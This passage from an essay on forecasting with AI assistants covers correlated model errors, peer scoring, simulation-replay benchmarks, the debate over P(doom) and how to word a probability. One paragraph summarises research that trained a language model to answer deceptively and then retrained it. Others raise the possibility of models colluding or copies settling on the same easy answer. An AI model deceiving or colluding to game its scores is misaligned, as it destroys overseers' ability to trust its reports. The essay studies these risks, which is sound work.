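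*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of the shared outcome by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options would tempt anyone, so pairs of people might also agree more than a third of the time.

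A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But 8.9% of false claims were still accepted by both models, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs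 from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

The gain is so small because lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 only slightly reduces the share of false claims that both models accept. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that share is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. It would be 4% if their errors were independent. Making each model more accurate helps more. If each accepted only 15% of false claims, both would accept 6.8% at a correlation of 0.36.

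Of these studies, only Spiro's used forecasts, but they give good reason to doubt reciprocal scores from panels of AI systems. Copies of one model are the extreme case. Without communicating, they could all settle on the same easy answer, as Anna, Bob and Charlie would if they all wrote 0.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) contains the closest test of peer scoring on language models. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's later and earlier probabilities for the first model's answer. If that probability rises from 40% to 60%, the score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

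Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then used these scores to retrain it. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. However, the questions had known answers, in subjects such as maths and law, so honest models had a truth to agree on. The proofs also cover only one deceptive model, not several that collude. And an answer based on a shared mistake can be just as useful as a correct one for predicting what other models will say.

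An organiser could reduce the problem by scoring AI forecasters against a panel of people, or by mixing in questions that will resolve soon. The second approach would catch systems whose forecasts agree with each other but don't match what happens, at least on the kinds of question that do resolve.

### Earlier signs

Organisers can also score forecasts of events that should happen on the way to the distant one. FutureSearch's system did something like this when it proposed a follow-up question about a 25% fall in colds by 2035. An even earlier sign might be the success of a new nasal spray in a large trial by 2032. Here are two invented sets of forecasts.

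| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Spray works in a large trial by 2032 | 20% | 50% |
| Infections halve by 2040 if it works | 30% | 13% |
| Infections halve by 2040 if it doesn't | 1.25% | 1% |
| Infections halve by 2040 | 7% | 7% |

The assistants agree on 7%, but for quite different reasons. The trial will allow only the first line to be scored, eight years before 2040. If the spray works, A's forecast should rise to 30% and B's to 13%, but the trial can't show which of those new forecasts is better.

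For the plant, an assistant could forecast small leaks, which are more common than serious accidents. A good record on leaks would be relevant if the same faults cause both, but misleading if leaks come mostly from worn seals and serious accidents mostly from operator mistakes.

Breaking a question into parts may also improve the forecast. When Bosse and colleagues tried this on some of their questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

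### Worlds that can be replayed

The Forecasting Research Institute has extended its Freeciv tests to include a city-building game called Micropolis and a model of epidemics. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused each simulation, gave 24 language models a written report on its state, and asked for forecasts. They then continued the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city has a major fire in 30 of the 1,000 runs, the probability of a fire is about 3%.

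The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the share of replays in which the event happens, which removes nearly all the luck. With 1,000 replays, the standard error of that share is only about 1.5 percentage points, so one question, rather than about 270, is enough to tell a forecast of 72% from a correct 60%.

Replays are especially useful for rare events. On Micropolis questions about events that happened in at most 5% of replays, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of this gap arises because the researchers picked events they knew to be rare, and a sensible forecaster who didn't know that would often guess too high. Still, eight of the 24 models did worse than using the rate at which similar events happened in other cities.

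In Freeciv, none of the models beat the base rates from other games on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. When Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the later game, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so these results probably understate what a full AI forecaster could do.

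Simulations can also settle causal questions that no market can. In the epidemic model, the researchers replayed the same outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every question about the campaign did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. An earlier version of the benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), made similar comparisons in Freeciv by changing a civilisation's government or adding 500 gold to its treasury.

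It is less clear how well a good score in a game predicts skill at real forecasts. The models' game rankings correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with their rankings on FutureEval and Prophet Arena, which use real events, but at only 0.37 with their rankings on ForecastBench. Generally more capable models tend to do well on all of these, and after adjusting for general capability, the evidence for any separate link is inconclusive.

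At least one weakness does appear in both settings. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecast's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. They exceeded it 56% of the time when models forecast Freeciv games 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time when models forecast historical American measles outbreaks 20 weeks ahead. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

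The replays also start from the complete state of the simulation, while the models are given only a report. If researchers could replay the chemical plant, each run would start with whichever valve was installed, so the accident rate would be either 1% or 7%, and the score would penalise an assistant for its sensible forecast of 4%.

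## Should an assistant give a single number at all, and what should it add?

Some events have no close precedents, and we may never be able to score forecasts of them. An assistant asked about such an event could give a percentage anyway or decline. People have argued about this choice most over the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a theory. Astronomers can use both to estimate asteroid risk, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones using physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have only their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

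They point out that these numbers differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave at most a hundredth of that. These gaps remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

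Alexander's earlier post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving numbers for events like these. Suppose a team of experts concludes that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. Space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Alexander also cites the records of good forecasters. When Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, gives events a 17% probability, about 17% of them happen, and an oil trader who relies on its numbers will do better than one who guesses. He sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event, and says anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

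The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities and don't mind if companies use them. They object to basing public policy on these probabilities, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment.

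They disagree mainly about whether a good record on ordinary questions supports a forecast about an extraordinary one. Narayanan and Kapoor say it does not. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, they argue, nobody should take the possibility of a landing more seriously.

Alexander's best reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to make the judgment. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI seems more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker. A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to weigh such considerations even if it never writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk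 is so hard to estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that a number can seem better founded than the hunch behind it, and that officials may turn it back into a hunch anyway. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

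Later evidence gives some support to their doubts about whether forecasting skill carries over, though not in the direction they expected. They suspected that forecasters overestimated the danger from AI, and they trusted superforecasters more than AI experts. But Todd's review found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. Forecasting AI progress is different from forecasting extinction, but the two are much more alike than forecasting elections and forecasting extinction.

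### Can a record expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record can show that someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

This argument is overstated. In its example, the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference. About 800 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, and an organiser who could pick them out would need only those.

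Bigger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, another gives each of them one in a million, and none happens. The odds that the second forecaster is right, rather than the first, go up by a factor of about 20. We can therefore use forecasters' records to catch exaggerated risks for chemical plants, because there are hundreds of plants. We can't do this for human extinction, which has no such group of similar cases, so the argument about records depends on the argument about reference classes.

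### A range instead of a number

An assistant that is unsure of its 4% could say "2 to 10%" instead. Theories of imprecise probability represent a state of belief with a set of probabilities rather than a single one. In the invented records, the accident rate was 2% for plants that store chlorine, 4% for the old ones among them, and 10% for old ones that had failed an inspection. An assistant with no good reason to prefer one of these classes could keep all three rates in its set.

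In de Finetti's betting interpretation, someone with a credence of 4% in an accident has one fair price, 4 cents, for a ticket that pays $1 if the accident happens. Someone with a range of 2 to 10% should buy the ticket below 2 cents and sell it above 10 cents, but between those prices they don't have to do either.

Alexander sees no need to state how much evidence is behind a probability. He gives a 50% probability of heads for both a fair coin and a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows, and people who want to know about the evidence can ask.

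In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) wants forecasters to report their ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn's measure of the evidence for rolling a star, called Belief, is 1/6 because one side certainly has a star. The measure of what the evidence leaves open, called Plausibility, is 4/6 because two sides certainly don't. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. Lohn suggests 1/3 as a reasonable probability of rolling a star, since one of the three visible sides has one. That assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side were as likely as not to have a star, the probability would be 42%.

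Lohn shows that a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe can represent very different states of evidence. It could reflect 25% certainty that the catastrophe will happen, 75% certainty that it won't, and no ignorance. It could also reflect 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance.

The method can also overstate ignorance. To allow for an unreliable expert, Lohn multiplies the certainties for and against an event by the expert's reliability and counts the rest as ignorance. Suppose a user treats the assistant's 4% as 4% certainty of an accident and 96% certainty of none, but considers the assistant 50% reliable. Belief in an accident is then 2% and Plausibility is 52%. Nobody who knows how rarely chemical plants have serious accidents would take the 52% seriously, because the accident records are still reliable even if the assistant isn't. Lohn does say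 that probability works well when evidence is plentiful, so the method suits AI catastrophe better than chemical plants.

### When the threshold falls inside the range

A range is least helpful when a decision depends on whether the probability is above or below some figure inside it. Suppose the plant's neighbour could pay $5,000 for work on her house that would prevent $100,000 of damage in an accident. If she cares only about average costs, she should pay when the risk is above 5%.

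| Risk of an accident | Expected cost without the work | Cost with the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 4% | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $5,000 |

If the assistant answers 4% or "1 to 4%", she should keep her money. If it answers "2 to 10%", she needs another rule to decide. If she acts on the highest figure in the range, she pays for the work, but she would also pay if the range were 0.1 to 10%. If she uses the midpoint, 6%, she pays as well. The assistant probably knows better than she does which part of the range is most likely, and a range alone leaves that information out.

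Ranges can also make people pass up a guaranteed gain. If someone with the 2 to 10% range bets only when the bet is favourable at every probability in the range, they will turn down a 3-cent ticket that pays $1 if there is an accident. They will also turn down a later offer of a 92-cent ticket that pays $1 if there isn't one. Together the tickets would have cost 95 cents and paid $1. Anyone with a single credence would have bought at least one of them, and someone at 4% would have bought both. People who use ranges can avoid this if they know both offers are coming and consider them together.

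A range is also harder to score than a single number, which the Brier score requires. If an assistant gives a range of 2 to 10% for many events, an organiser could check whether between 2 and 10 of every 100 happen. But an assistant that always said "0 to 100%" would always pass, so the organiser would have to penalise wide ranges.

These problems mostly disappear if the assistant gives both a number and a range, as in "about 4%, though 2 to 10% would be defensible". The user can act on the 4%, an organiser can score it, and the range shows that it is rough. Adding the range may reduce trust only a little. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a research summary, reports that people trusted a figure slightly less when it came with numerical uncertainty, but didn't think worse of its source. When the uncertainty was in words, they trusted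 the source slightly less. That research dealt with facts and figures, and people may react differently to forecasts.

### What rounding costs

In 1961, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that it had about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

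Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount this episode and measure how much vague language reduces accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bands, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. Two bands correspond roughly to "likely" and "unlikely", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases such as "very unlikely". The table shows how much this worsened the average Brier score.

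| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were already very good. If an event given 1% doesn't happen, the forecast scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7% makes that score about fifty times worse but adds only 0.005. The superforecasters' median losses were smaller (10%, 55% and 142%), though still large with only two or three bands.

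Rounding does the most damage near the ends of the scale. With two bands, the election forecast of 72% becomes 75%, but the accident forecast of 4% becomes 25%. With seven bands, they become 79% and 7%. The change from 4% to 7% hardly affects the Brier score, but it moves the forecast above the neighbour's 5% threshold.

For most people, though, precise small probabilities were of doubtful value. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that band, the average score got 3.4% worse but the median got 0.5% better. Superforecasters lost accuracy on both measures. The best AI forecasters now score about as well as superforecasters, so rounding might reduce their accuracy as much, but this study covered only people.

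The results are better evidence against vague words than in favour of "72%" over "70%", because about three quarters of the original forecasts were multiples of 5%. The study also provides little evidence about forecasts for 2040, because people made their forecasts 76 days ahead on average. It probably understates the loss from using words, because readers don't always take a phrase to mean the middle of its band, as Kennedy's mistake shows.

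### What OpenAI asks of its models

Despite this evidence, OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), say that models should express uncertainty in conversational language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer explicitly requests them. The guidelines also say that a model should be clearer about its uncertainty the more uncertain it is and the more a mistake could harm the user.

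A neighbour who asks "how likely is an accident?" hasn't explicitly requested a percentage, so a model that followed this advice might answer "unlikely". But the advice is about how models express uncertainty in their answers, and in a forecast the probability is the answer. OpenAI lists predictions as one source of a model's uncertainty, alongside outdated information and limited knowledge. Its guidance on expressing uncertainty doesn't cover what a probability for a future event means.

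In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the approved answer, the assistant says it can't predict how she will respond, then offers advice. The rejected answer is "I'm sure she'll forgive you", so the example doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept an estimate such as "perhaps 40%".

OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is a poor guide to forecasting without a measure of how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If the steps were equal, a model that gave the governing party a 72% chance of winning would do best to predict a win with full confidence. Compared with hedging, it would gain a step 72% of the time and lose one 28% of the time. Hedging is better only if the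 drop from a hedged to a confident wrong answer is more than about 2.6 times the gain from a hedged to a confident right one. OpenAI adds that the ranking isn't a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

The company later revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of these changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention percentages, but the August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

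### Four ways to say 4%

If an assistant gives a percentage, each reading of it suggests a different wording. The records in these examples are invented.

| Reading | Wording | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "Old chlorine plants had a serious accident in 4% of the 2,500 plant-years on record." | Whether the count is right, and whether this plant belongs in the group |
| Belief | "I'd put the chance of a serious accident this year at 4%." | Whether the assistant gives 96% for no accident in a new chat, and keeps to 4% when the user mentions a hunch |
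| Evidence | "Given its age, its chlorine and the accident records, the plant has about a 4% risk this year." | Whether these facts are true, and whether an important one is missing |
| Track record | "My method gives 4%. Of the last 500 events it gave 3 to 5%, 21 happened." | Whether the forecasts and outcomes are real, and whether the questions resembled this one |

The belief wording is the most natural in conversation, but the user can check little except its consistency. The frequency wording is the easiest to verify, but strictly it isn't about this plant this year, so it could be true and still badly mislead the neighbour if the plant failed its last inspection.

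The evidence wording is the most useful before the outcome is known, because a user who knows about the failed inspection can see that the assistant left it out. She still can't check how the assistant got from the listed facts to 4%. The track-record wording supports that step indirectly, by showing that the method's numbers have matched outcomes before. But a model doesn't automatically have a record of how its past forecasts turned out, so the developer would have to keep one and supply it.

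### What to put beside the number

An assistant can combine these wordings in a few sentences. For the plant, it might say: "I'd put the chance of a serious accident this year at about 4%. Old chlorine plants had serious accidents in 100 of 2,500 plant-years. I couldn't find out whether the owner has replaced the faulty valve. I'd say 1% if it has been replaced and 7% if it hasn't."

The last sentence is the most valuable part for the neighbour. If she acts on 4%, she doesn't pay for the work on her house, and her expected cost is $4,000. If she phones the plant first, she has a 50% chance of hearing that the valve is new. In that case she skips the work, and her expected cost is $1,000. Otherwise she pays $5,000 for the work. Her average cost is $3,000, so the call is worth $1,000 to her. She could not have learned from a range of 1 to 7% that one phone call could settle the question.

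To check whether the valve affects the forecast as the assistant says, she can open a new chat, say that the old valve is still in place, and see whether the answer is close to 7%.

The election forecast can come with a similar statement, such as "80% if the party leads in the final polls and 48% if it doesn't". If the party has a 75% chance of leading, the weighted average of these is 72%. Before the vote, users can then see whether the assistant changes its forecast as it said it would.

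The assistant should also give its record on similar questions, if the developer has one, and the number of cases. "21 of 500" is more informative than "well calibrated", but the neighbour should also be told if only twelve of the 500 questions were about industrial accidents.

Users can ask for some of this themselves. Lohn recommends that anyone discussing a risk also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have doubts about the numbers, want forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind each forecast. Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) argue that percentages can't capture every kind of uncertainty that professionals face. They want each profession to help decide how AI systems express uncertainty, which seems sensible for doctors or engineers but is less useful to an ordinary user with a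 single question.

An assistant should also state what its forecast assumes people will do. Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the probability of extinction is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. The assistant's 4% might depend on a safety inspection taking place in March. If the inspector cancelled it because the risk was only 4%, the forecast would be too low.
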